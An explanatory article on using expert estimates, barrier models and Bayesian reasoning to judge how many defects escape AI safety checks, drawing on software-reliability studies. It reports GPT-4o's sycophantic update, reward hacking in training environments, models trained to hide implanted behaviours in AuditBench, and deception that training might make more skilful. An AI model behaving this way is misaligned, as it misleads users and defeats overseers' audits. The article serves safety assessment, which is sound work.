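# Expert estimates of defect rates and safety-check effectiveness in AI development

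## Why AI developers need estimated defect rates

A defect rate is the number of flaws that a development process introduces per unit of work. Engineers in many industries estimate how many flaws remain in a finished product by combining this rate with the share of flaws that their inspections catch. AI developers have hardly any such figures, but they can ask experts to estimate them under a disciplined procedure, a practice that is established in nuclear safety and recent in AI. They need these estimates at every release, when someone must judge how likely it is that a serious flaw remains in a model that has passed its reviews and tests.

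OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff tested the update with offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts), safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with internal experts. They also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those to the old one. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, and by the Sunday after the rollout it was clear that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on the Monday.

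A *defect* is a flaw in the data, training, evaluation, code or configuration that enters during development and could lead to unsafe behaviour. The defect in GPT-4o was in the training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A *check* is any activity meant to find defects before they do harm, and OpenAI ran several kinds.

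The *introduction rate* is the expected number of defects of a given kind per stated unit of work, such as one model release. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, so one sycophancy defect would give a crude rate of 0.2 per update, assuming no other update had one that went unnoticed. The *detection probability* is the chance that a check finds a defect of a given kind that any earlier checks missed. *Residual defects* remain after the last check. At least one reached the public in April 2025.

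The more likely a check is to detect a defect, the more reassuring a pass is. Suppose staff put the chance of a serious behavioural defect at 20% before running a check that never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nine such defects in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If it finds one in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 18%. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so its good results on other evaluations were weak evidence about it. Whether to trust the good metrics or the uneasy testers depended on how often each would have caught this kind of defect, and the company's account gives no figure for either.

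Such decisions now come up before release as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers. In each, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

### Why the records are missing

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* is an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who turned to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, published it in a series of personal opinions. According to the essay, safety and reliability engineers usually have years if not decades of historical data, along with detailed causal models of the industrial process. Frontier AI laboratories have benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. Engineers in mature industries also tell decision-makers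 the risk if nobody acts, the proposed measures, and the "residual risk" that would remain with those measures in place. The essay's author knew of no major AI laboratory that had published anything resembling a concrete estimate of residual risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, still gives its overall assessment in words, as "Very low, but higher than for previous models."

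The contrast is real, but less sharp than the essay suggests. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared five safety-critical industries and found that nuclear analysts take their failure probabilities from expert judgement as well as from historical data and component tests. A mature industry, however, can use its record to correct those judgements. According to the MIRI essay, NASA accepts a crewed mission if the estimated chance that the crew will die is no higher than 1 in 270, but crewed launches have failed at a rate closer to 1%. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophic failure of an AI system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that concern risk modellers have not occurred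 and the near misses are poorly documented.

Ordinary defects are much more common than catastrophes, but AI developers still have difficulty building up a useful record of them. One obstacle is that systems and methods change between releases, so last year's count comes from a process that no longer exists. Anthropic, for example, had relied on the fact that its earlier models showed no sign of coherent dangerous goals as evidence about the next model, which came out of a broadly similar process. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

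Developers also publish few of their failures. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson and colleagues drew on, worried that developers highlight positive examples and leave failures out. This may be starting to change. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. Calculating a defect rate from a list of incidents would still require a count of the releases or training runs in which nothing went wrong.

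Measuring the introduction rate for a stage of work also requires tracing each defect back to the stage that produced it. When OpenAI did this for the GPT-4o update, it had full access to its own process but could say only that the combined changes "may have played a part". Outsiders have less information. According to Jackson and colleagues, historical data often show that an incident occurred but give no detail on the tools or capabilities involved, and it is hard to determine how far an AI system, rather than the people using it, was responsible.

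The worst gap concerns the defects that checks miss, which by definition nobody has counted. Before training begins, Anthropic examines its training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for, among other things, ways a model could earn reward without doing the task as intended. Staff found and fixed numerous problems, but they know that some problematic environments got through. According to the report, the company has not quantified how effective the examination is. Its effectiveness can't be calculated from the number of defects found alone. If the examination found 50 defects, its detection probability would be 91% if it missed five and 10% if it missed 450.

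Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which become apparent in normal operation, from hidden failures, such as a flat spare tyre, which stay unnoticed until someone needs the part. A MIRI publication raises the concern that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to deceive more skilfully, in which case developers would observe fewer failures even though the defect remained.

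An error in Anthropic's training shows that a defect can persist unnoticed from one model to the next. Claude models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers want to use this text as evidence of a model's intentions, so they prefer that training neither reward nor punish its contents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

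Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that an audit of 100 random samples would likely have caught the 8% error, provided the inspector knew that exposure of the chain of thought counts as a fault. It judged that an earlier error, which touched fewer than 0.01% of samples, would have been harder to spot. At an error rate of 8%, 100 random samples include no faulty one only about twice in 10,000 audits; at 0.01%, they include a faulty one in about one audit in a hundred. The detection probability is the chance that the audit includes a faulty sample multiplied by the chance that the inspector recognises it. The first chance can be calculated from the error rate, but the second depends on people and instructions, and somebody has to estimate it unless the inspectors are tested. Redwood called its own reconstruction of the events wild speculation, and a structured procedure tries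 to improve on informal guesses of this kind.

### What an expert estimate states

An expert estimate is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. It expresses the expert's degree of belief, even when the expert knows the subject very well. *Expert elicitation* refers to structured procedures for obtaining such distributions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the goal of any elicitation method as a single distribution that represents the current state of expert opinion about the uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues place these methods within Bayesian statistics, where the elicited distribution serves as a "prior" that analysts revise as results come in. A measurement of the same quantity would be a count, such as 14 finds among 20 deliberately planted defects.

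In practice, experts seldom draw a whole curve. Under the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and an interval. For example, an engineer might guess that a release introduces three defects in the reward code, with a 90% interval from one to ten. This means she sees a 10% chance that the true number is outside that range, usually split equally between below one and above ten. A single miss therefore does not prove her wrong, but over many questions, about 90% of her 90% intervals should contain the true value. If only half of them do, she is overconfident. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called *calibration*.

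The width of an interval can reflect variation between projects or ignorance of a quantity that is already fixed. Risk analysts call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Because projects differ, even a team that knows its average defect count exactly will introduce more defects in some releases than in others. A finished model has a definite number of defects, so any uncertainty about that number is epistemic. More study reduces epistemic uncertainty, but variation between future releases persists unless the team changes the way it works.

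Mixing random variation in the number of defects with uncertainty about the average can distort the estimated chance that a release contains a serious defect. Suppose that residual defects occur independently, and that past releases have left one serious defect on average. The chance that the next release contains at least one is then 63%. Now suppose that nobody knows the average, and the experts think it equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9. Their expected number of defects is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to 47%. That figure is the average of a chance of about 10% and a chance of about 85%, and a manager who knew this might delay the release to find out which applied.

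Touzet and colleagues make a related point with a ladder of risk analyses that Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. The second-highest level has a single risk curve that merges natural variability with gaps in knowledge, while the highest has a family of curves whose spread shows, for example, how much experts disagree. Readers of AI risk figures need to know which kind of spread a figure shows. The main output of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) is a distribution of epistemic uncertainty about *expected* annual harm, so its upper end shows how high the average might be, and a single bad year could be worse.

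### When an estimate is worth making

Touzet and colleagues write that analysts would ideally test each step of a risk scenario under conditions close to real deployment, or take its probability from past incidents. Because such tests are intractable and the incident data are lacking, analysts instead ask specialists, for instance, how likely a given safeguard is to fail. These estimates let a developer compare risks, find the step where a remedy would help most, and attach a level of confidence to each figure. Touzet and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of elicitation. Experts are prone to cognitive biases, a rigorous procedure takes much time and money, and outsiders can hardly validate the result. They also warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give a number more weight than its accuracy deserves, especially when it looks precise.

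Developers have alternatives to expert estimates of defect rates. They can borrow data from a field with better records, such as conventional software, and argue that the two fields are similar enough. They can run an experiment, for example by planting defects and counting how many a check finds. Or they can use qualitative judgement and call a risk "low" or "very low". This is quick and avoids false precision, but it gives no way to combine the results of several checks.

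Some engineers reject estimated probabilities for their most important decisions. SUBSAFE, the US Navy programme that certifies submarines against flooding, accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, so it does not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification. This is a serious objection, and AI developers cannot fully answer it at present. But they cannot follow SUBSAFE's approach either because, as Touzet and colleagues concede, nobody can yet verify the safety of an advanced AI system to that standard. Even in submarine work, analysts use probabilities for new technologies that have no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

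An estimate seems worth making when the number could change a decision and nobody can measure it in time. How good the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a rough or merely directional figure may be enough to rank safety measures, while a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Experts also struggle to give informed judgements without any prior data to calibrate on.

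A developer should check for a defect directly when doing so takes little effort. Redwood thought that noticing the chain-of-thought error in the earlier Claude models should have taken a few person-hours, which is less than a panel of experts would need to estimate how likely the error was. Jackson and colleagues think elicitation is increasingly used in AI partly to compensate for weak evaluations, and they caution that relying heavily on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement.

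## Calculating how many defects escape the checks

In 2002, Bloomfield and Guerra's *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* showed how to calculate how many defects remain from introduction rates and detection probabilities. Their *barrier model* represents development as stages that introduce defects and a series of reviews and tests that stops some of them. They wanted to argue that software for safety-critical products was reliable before there were any failures in service to count. Estimating the remaining defects helped because an earlier theory could convert that estimate into a limit on the failure rate.

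### From introduction rates to residual defects

Take one kind of defect and suppose that R of them enter a release on average. The first check has a detection probability D₁, so it finds R × D₁ of them and leaves R × (1 − D₁). The next check can find only what is still there, and it leaves R × (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂). Each further check multiplies the number of remaining defects by its own chance of missing one. Adding up the results for all kinds of defect gives the formula:

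N = Σᵢ Rᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − Dⱼᵢ)

Here N is the expected number of residual defects, Rᵢ is the introduction rate for defects of kind i, and Dⱼᵢ is the probability that check j finds a defect of kind i. Σ adds over the kinds of defect, and Π multiplies over the checks. The product includes only checks that take place after the defect is introduced, so for a coding mistake it leaves out the earlier design review. Bloomfield and Guerra counted defects per 1,000 lines of code, but the formula works equally well per model release, as long as every rate uses the same unit.

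The multiplication is valid only if each detection probability applies to the defects that earlier checks missed. Different checks often miss the same defects, so the ones that remain tend to be harder to detect. A detection probability from a trial on defects that have not been through earlier checks is therefore usually too high for the second or third check in a series.

Each check needs a separate detection probability for each kind of defect because it can be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another. Bloomfield and Guerra give the example of module tests, which exercise one part of a program at a time. These should find a large share of coding faults and a smaller share of design faults, which a tester may notice while devising the tests. They should find an even smaller share of requirements faults, since a module can meet the requirements and still do the wrong thing. In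 the project that Bloomfield and Guerra studied most closely, the checks were about ten times less effective against requirements faults than against design and coding faults. The model therefore predicted that most of the faults reaching customers would be requirements faults, which a single detection rate for all faults would have concealed.

AI audits show similar differences. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each implanted with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not reveal the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent with auditing tools investigated the models, and its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained them. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and better adversarial training made the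 audit harder still. A single detection probability for "hidden behaviours" could therefore be badly wrong for a developer whose models acquire such behaviours mostly from demonstrations.

However, splitting defects into finer kinds increases the number of inputs a model needs. Each kind needs one introduction rate, plus a detection probability for each check, so a model with five kinds and three checks already has 20 inputs. Bloomfield and Guerra kept their model simple because they doubted that anyone could find enough data for a more detailed one.

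### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an AI developer reviews its training material before training, runs tests during training and audits the finished model. Two kinds of defect enter before the review. Kind A is faulty grading in a training environment, which rewards the model for something other than the intended task. Kind B is training data that causes a hidden unsafe behaviour.

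| | Kind A: faulty grading | Kind B: data causing hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Defects introduced per release | 20 | 2 |
| Detection probability of the review | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Defects left after the review | 8 | 1.6 |
| Detection probability of the test | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Defects left after the test | 4 | 1.12 |
| Detection probability of the audit | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Residual defects | 2.4 | 0.56 |

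For grading defects (kind A), the number that escape the checks is 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4, or 12%. For defects that cause hidden behaviour (kind B), it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56, or 28%.

The developer would get a misleading answer if it kept one set of figures for both kinds of defect. Together, the three checks find about 19 of the 22 defects, or 87%. Applying this overall rate to kind B would give 0.27 residual defects, less than half the correct number. The overall rate mostly reflects the grading defects, because there are ten times as many of them as kind B defects.

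The formula can also help a developer decide where to improve. Suppose the developer can raise the detection probability for kind B by 0.2 in either the review or the audit. Improving the review (from 0.2 to 0.4) would reduce the residual defects from 0.56 to 0.42, while improving the audit (from 0.5 to 0.7) would reduce them to 0.34. Improving the audit helps more because it cuts the chance of missing a defect by two fifths, compared with a quarter for the review. Halving the number of defects introduced would help more than either, since it would halve the number that remain.

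### The chance that no defect remains

The expected number of residual defects is an average over many similar releases. To find the chance that a particular release has at least one, the developer must also assume how the number varies. A common assumption is that defects enter and escape independently at a steady average rate. The number of residual defects then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. For kind B, this is e^(−0.56), or 57%, so the chance of at least one residual defect is 43%. For kind A, the chance of at least one is 91%. About one release in 20 would be free of both kinds.

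Defects do not always enter independently. One wrong instruction to the people who prepare training data could put the same flaw into four datasets. If kind B defects only ever escaped in groups of four, an average of 0.56 per release would mean that 14% of releases had any. If no release could have more than one, 56% would have one, which is the highest share possible with that average. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) uses the general rule that if the expected number of defects N is below one, the chance of having none is at least 1 − N, whatever the distribution. A developer that doubts the Poisson assumption can therefore quote 56% as an upper limit on the chance that a release has any kind B defects, provided that it trusts the estimate of 0.56.

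That trust is hard to justify because, as Bishop and Bloomfield admit, it is difficult to be sure that an estimate of N is close to the true number, particularly when the estimate is below one. Estimates that low may not be rare if analysts count only dangerous defects. Bishop and Bloomfield report that only 3% to 10% of defects were hazardous in some safety-related systems, so ten residual defects would include between 0.3 and one hazardous defect on average.

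### One defect that is present or absent

Sometimes the question is whether a model has one particular defect, rather than how many it has. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain hidden unsafe behaviour. The model then passes the review, the test and the audit, which are each as likely to detect this behaviour as a defect of kind B. Their joint miss probability, the chance that all three miss the defect if it is there, is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

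Imagine 1,000 models in this position. The defect is present in 200 of them, and 56 of those (28%) pass every check. The other 800 do not have it and also pass, if the checks never raise a false alarm. Of the 856 models that pass, 56 have the defect, which is about 6.5%. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(defect, given that all checks passed) = (0.20 × 0.28) / (0.20 × 0.28 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.056 / 0.856 ≈ 0.065

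The 1 in the denominator is the chance that a model without the defect passes. If false alarms reduced this chance to 0.7, a pass would be weaker evidence, and the probability of the defect after a pass would be about 9%.

Odds make it easy to track how each passed check changes the chance of a defect. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. If there are no false alarms, each pass multiplies the odds by that check's probability of missing the defect. The odds fall to 0.20 after the review (a probability of about 17%), 0.14 after the test (about 12%) and 0.07 after the audit (about 6.5%). The audit lowers the odds the most because it is the most likely to find this defect.

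Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derived the same formula for computer programs. They used it to show that the probability that a program is faultless after passing a series of tests depends partly on how common faults were to begin with. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are faultless, and each faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. All 200 faultless programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being faultless. It would be a mistake to infer from the 5% that this chance is 95%. As they point out, the same inference would assign 95% both to a program by "notorious incompetents" and to one by the best company in the field if they passed the same tests, although nobody should trust them equally.

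The starting probability makes a similar difference for the hidden behaviour. If staff had thought it 60% likely instead of 20%, the same three passes would have left a probability of 30%. Both the starting figure and the detection probabilities therefore need justification.

A pass does not always change the expected number of defects in this way. Under the Poisson assumption, if the developer knows the introduction rate for certain, a release in which the checks find no kind B defects still has 0.56 of them on average. The assumption treats defects as being introduced and caught independently of one another, so the number found gives no information about the number missed. In practice nobody knows the rate for certain, and finding no defects is some evidence that it was low.

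Past records would be the natural source for the starting probability, but they have weaknesses even in conventional software. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo accept that the probability that no faults remain can be estimated from how many were present before checking and what share the checks catch. But they warn that nobody can be sure the current product resembles past ones, or know exactly how many faults those had. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998), Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics, even where freedom from defects was plausible. They meant very simple programs that engineers had checked with great effort, or narrow claims with a formal proof, such as that a program cannot get stuck waiting for itself. A large language model fits neither description, so it seems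 more sensible to ask about specific kinds of defect than whether a model has any at all.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Experts will be uncertain about every input to these formulas. *Monte Carlo sampling* shows how uncertain this makes the result, whereas multiplying their best guesses gives only a single number. A computer draws one value at random from the distribution of each introduction rate and each detection probability, calculates N from these values, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle value of N is the median estimate, and the central 90% of the values form the 90% interval.

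A miniature version shows what happens. Suppose that the introduction rate for kind B is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the joint miss probability is equally likely to be 0.14 or 0.42. The averages are still 2 and 0.28. If the two quantities are unrelated, there are four equally likely combinations:

| Introduction rate | Joint miss probability | Expected residual defects | Chance of at least one |
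|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 72% |

The average number of residual defects is still 0.56, but the developer now knows there is a one-in-four chance that the true average is 1.26, more than twice as high. The chance of at least one residual defect, averaged over the four cases, falls from 43% to 38%, similar to the drop in the earlier example of an unknown average.

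These results depend on the assumption that the introduction rate and the miss probability are unrelated. Bloomfield and Guerra warn that projects with many faults may also have poor reviews, because the problem is new or the team is under stress. If the high introduction rate always comes with the high miss probability, as it might in a rushed release, only the first and last rows of the table are possible, each with a probability of one half. The average number of residual defects then rises from 0.56 to 0.70, and the bad case becomes twice as likely. A simulation that draws each input independently will miss this effect, so analysts need to ask experts whether the inputs are likely to rise and fall together.

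Bloomfield and Guerra gave their own inputs as distributions, mostly gamma distributions, which cannot go below zero and have a long tail of high values. They set each distribution's average from project data and its peak from a histogram. They then used a modelling tool called Analytica to calculate the resulting uncertainty in the number of residual faults and to identify which inputs contributed most to it. They aimed only for a rough estimate, because safety arguments often need a figure only to within a factor of ten.

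### A trial on two software projects

Bloomfield and Guerra tried the model on two safety-critical projects at the same company. Project A was a small program of about 1,500 lines, all new. It had unusually full records because its customer and regulators watched it closely. The development plan described one pass through the usual stages, from requirements to testing. Document dates and conversations with the team showed that there had been two, because the client had changed the requirements and the team had to modify about 70% of the code. Bloomfield and Guerra therefore modelled the actual process, with its two rounds of checks.

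They also had to decide what counted as a fault. For every change in the records, they noted where the problem arose, how the team found it, and whether the change corrected an error. Most changes improved documents or responded to the new requirements. Counting every change as a fault would have greatly inflated the estimated introduction rate. An AI developer that used its internal issue tracker as a defect record would need to sort the entries in the same way.

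To estimate the detection probability of a check, Bloomfield and Guerra divided the faults it found by all the faults found at that stage or later. This gives an upper limit, because it leaves out the faults that nobody ever found. In the invented example, the review finds 12 of the 17.6 grading defects that the three checks find between them, which gives an estimate of 0.68 instead of the true 0.6. The audit is the last check, so its estimate is 1, although it catches only 40% of the defects that reach it. Bloomfield and Guerra corrected their upper limits using the model's prediction of how many faults were left.

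Code and design reviews in Project A caught at most about 30% of the faults, compared with 40% to 90% in other industrial projects and experiments. Tests caught at most 37% to 48%, compared with 60% to 90% elsewhere. Bloomfield and Guerra could not tell whether the company's checks lacked rigour or its real-time software, in which timing errors matter, was harder to check. Either way, a manager who relied on industry figures would have overestimated how many faults the reviews caught.

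They then ran several versions of the model, some with generic industry figures and others with figures from the company or from Project A. The highest prediction of residual faults was 2.8 times the lowest. Replacing the generic introduction rates with the company's own raised the prediction by only about 5%, but replacing the generic detection probabilities with those of Project A more than doubled it. Generic inputs gave a result within a factor of two to three of the detailed calibrations. These comparisons are between versions of the same model, so they do not show that any version was right.

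Project B allowed the model to be tested against real results. It had 12,500 lines of code, of which about 2,500 were new. With figures from Project A, the model gave a 50% chance that Project B had between two and seven residual faults, with a middle value of about four. Users had found five, though there may have been others they had not found. The result is encouraging, but it is only one result, and many other numbers would also have fitted such a wide range. Bloomfield and Guerra had doubts about the accuracy of their Project B model because the company withheld further information for commercial reasons. The team had also found so few faults during development that the project was barely within the model's normal range.

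The trial also showed that the number of defects found is a poor guide to how well the checks work. When Bloomfield and Guerra scaled all the detection probabilities up or down, the total number of faults found hardly changed, but the number remaining changed a great deal. In the invented example, if each check became a quarter less effective at finding grading defects, the number found would fall from 17.6 to 15.2, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation, while the number remaining would double from 2.4 to 4.8. Bloomfield and Guerra therefore recommend recording how many faults each stage finds, not only the total.

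Their inputs came mostly from project records and published data. They considered it an advantage that they relied less on expert opinion about how well each method works than COQUALMO, a comparable model that drew heavily on expert panels. They still had to use judgement where the data were inadequate. For example, published rates for requirements faults varied so widely that they began by assuming the same rate as for coding faults.

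An AI developer would have to rely on judgement for much more of the model. Bloomfield and Guerra thought their method best suited to organisations that already keep good development records. They considered the danger of an "iceberg" of faults that no check had ever found, which would make all their estimates too low. They ruled it out because the company's products were small and had been in use for many years without signs of such faults. Frontier AI models are neither small nor long in use, so their developers can't rule it out on the same grounds. Bloomfield and Guerra wrote that an organisation without data on its own results could still use generic figures, but its predictions would have a wide spread. They thought even these predictions could help to reject "the more outlandish claims" about a system.

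### Detection rates for dangerous capabilities

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how often tests miss dangerous AI abilities, such as deception or help with making weapons. It places these abilities on a single scale of severity. The tests have a certain sensitivity at each level of the scale, and evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of how dangerous an AI model is. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the theory leaves out false alarms. If the sensitivity is a constant r, and an AI model has gone a distance d beyond a danger threshold, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is e^(−r × d). This is the barrier model's product of miss probabilities for a continuous series of tests, each with a small chance of success. In one illustration with invented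 numbers, evaluators with fairly insensitive tests have slightly less than a 10% chance of never noticing that AI models have crossed the threshold. That chance rises to 40% if the tests become much weaker just above the threshold, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder ones. Bova and colleagues could not derive real sensitivities from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models. The evaluations reported how often AI models schemed or completed tasks. Measuring how often such tests miss an ability that an AI model has would require separate experiments on the tests themselves.

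## How expert estimates have performed in software and engineering

Bloomfield and Guerra took most of their inputs from project records. In fields such as spacecraft, mobile networks, nuclear reactors and underwater robots, engineers with fewer records have asked experts for the missing numbers, and some later compared the estimates with results. Models built on expert judgement predicted fairly well how many defects a team would find. There is much less evidence about how well experts predict what a team will miss, because most of these projects kept no record of missed defects.

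### COQUALMO

Sunita Chulani and Barry Boehm of the University of Southern California published the Constructive Quality Model, or COQUALMO, in 1999. It extends COCOMO II, a method for estimating the cost of software projects, to also predict how many defects will remain after testing. *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements*, by Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, describes COQUALMO's two sub-models, which a company can use separately.

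One sub-model predicts how many defects developers introduce. It multiplies the size of the software by 21 parameters, which come from the factors that COCOMO II uses to predict cost, and makes separate predictions for requirements, design and coding defects. If a program of a given size would normally contain 100 coding defects, and one parameter adds 20%, another takes off 10% and the rest are neutral, the model predicts 100 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 108. Small errors in the parameters can build up. If all 21 were 5% too high, the prediction would be nearly three times as high as it should be.

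The other sub-model predicts how many of those defects three techniques remove: automated code analysis, peer reviews, and tests that run the program. A company rates its use of each technique on six levels, from "very low" to "extra high". The model has 54 fixed removal fractions, one for each combination of technique, level and type of defect. Experts set these fractions in a two-step Delphi study, in which they answered separately and then revised their answers after seeing the group's. The model calculates the remaining defects with the same multiplication as the barrier model, but adds a factor for each type of defect, which a company calculates from its own past projects.

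Beckhaus and colleagues used the experts' values to calculate the factor by which each step up a level reduces the number of remaining coding defects. The last column of this table shows the product of two of those factors.

| Technique | Reduction from very low to low | Reduction from low to nominal | Share left at nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis | 10% | 11% | 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | 30% | 25.7% | 0.52 |
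| Tests that run the program | 38% | 32% | 0.42 |

A team at the nominal level in all three techniques would therefore leave 0.80 × 0.52 × 0.42 = 17.5% of the coding defects that a team at the lowest level would. The same calculation gives about 1% for a team at the highest level. That figure is probably too low, because the removal fractions do not account for the fact that defects missed by other techniques are harder to remove.

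Beckhaus and colleagues applied the removal values to three development projects at two companies. They interviewed five people on each project to find out which levels its techniques had reached. Questionnaires alone had given inconsistent ratings in earlier trials, because staff struggled to compare their own work with the whole industry's. The interviewers got better answers by asking open questions and then giving examples from the project. Most of the quality managers agreed with the resulting advice on what to improve first. To check the experts' values, Beckhaus and colleagues recommended improving a technique and measuring whether the remaining defects fell by the predicted amount, but nobody had yet done this.

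Researchers at the University of Southern California later adapted the model for NASA flight projects. Their version, ODC COQUALMO, uses Orthogonal Defect Classification to divide requirements, design and coding defects into finer types, and links each type to risks during a flight. Studies of uncrewed missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory showed how common each type was. The researchers again used a Delphi survey to estimate the share of each type that a technique would detect.

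### Adjusting past results with expert judgement

COQUALMO's experts supplied values for the whole software industry. In *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008) instead asked experts how projects within one organisation differ, and took the general level of defects from that organisation's data. They tried this method, called HDCE (Hybrid Defect Content and Effectiveness), on software for Japanese spacecraft, where a team independent of the developers reviews the requirements documents.

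The method has three equations:

Defects found = defects present × effectiveness

Defects present = size × base density × (1 + a)

Effectiveness = base effectiveness × (1 + b)

Effectiveness is the share of existing defects that the review finds, so it serves as a detection probability. The base density is the number of defects per page in the best realistic project, and the base effectiveness is the review's effectiveness in the worst realistic conditions. The experts' judgements determine a, the increase in defects caused by the project's difficulties, and b, the improvement in the review from favourable conditions.

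To find out what influences the number of defects and the effectiveness of reviews, the researchers started with over 100 factors from published work and earlier discussions. One specialist in the field and one in measurement cut these to 39. Seven specialists with 5 to 25 years in the field then ranked them by importance. Their agreement was modest, ranging from 0.12 to 0.48 across six groups of factors on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The researchers kept five factors for the number of defects, such as how many organisations had a stake in the project, and five for effectiveness, such as how well the review team knew the system.

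They then described four levels for each factor. The levels for the number of stakeholders, for example, ranged from only a customer and a supplier to a customer, a supplier, several users and an international partner. The specialists estimated the percentage increase in defects between the lowest and highest levels. They gave a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and a Monte Carlo simulation combined their answers. The researchers discarded the answers of one specialist, who had misunderstood the questionnaire. The work took each specialist 112 minutes on average.

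The rest came from data on five past projects. For each project, the researchers divided the number of defects found by the number of pages, and then by (1 + a) and (1 + b), to get a basic rate of defects found per page. They used the median rate to predict how many defects would be found in new projects. If that rate were 0.1, the prediction for a 200-page document with a at 50% and b at 20% would be 200 × 0.1 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 36 defects.

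The researchers tested the method by predicting each project from the other four. On average, the predicted number of defects differed by 29.6% from the number actually found, compared with 76.5% for a model that used only the number of pages and the defects found in other projects. Leaving out size but keeping the experts' factors raised the error to 41.2%, and leaving out the factors for effectiveness raised it to 34.2%.

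These are good results for less than two hours of each specialist's time, but they come from only five projects. Kläs and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. The exact form of their test cannot reach that level with five projects, even if the experts' model does better in all five, so the evidence is slightly weaker than they suggest. The expert who rated the past projects on the ten factors also knew them and may have remembered which ones had many defects, an advantage that someone rating a new project would not have.

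An accurate prediction of the number of defects found is also weak evidence about the number missed, because the method estimates only the product of base density and base effectiveness. The 36 defects found in the example could be 90% of 40 or 30% of 120, and the spacecraft projects had no data on missed defects to distinguish between such possibilities.

### A test that included missed defects

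T-Mobile did have such data. In *Transparent Combination of Expert and Measurement Data for Defect Prediction*, Kläs, Elberzhager and colleagues (2010) applied the same method, now called HyDEEP, to a department that tested a telecommunications product before each release. The department had recorded the defects it found and those discovered later in use. Adding the two gave an estimate of how many defects had been present, and therefore of the share the tests had found.

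Three or four experts each spent about a day on the work. They identified five factors that affect the number of defects and five that affect the tests, and rated ten past releases on these factors. Two releases had implausibly few recorded defects, so the researchers left them out. They then predicted each of the remaining eight from the other seven. The table shows the average errors in both studies.

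| Basis of the prediction | Spacecraft: defects found | T-Mobile: defects present | T-Mobile: share found by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of past projects | 122.8% | 87% | 12% |
| Median adjusted for size | 76.5% | 40% | Not applicable |
| Past projects and expert factors | 29.6% | 30% | 10% |

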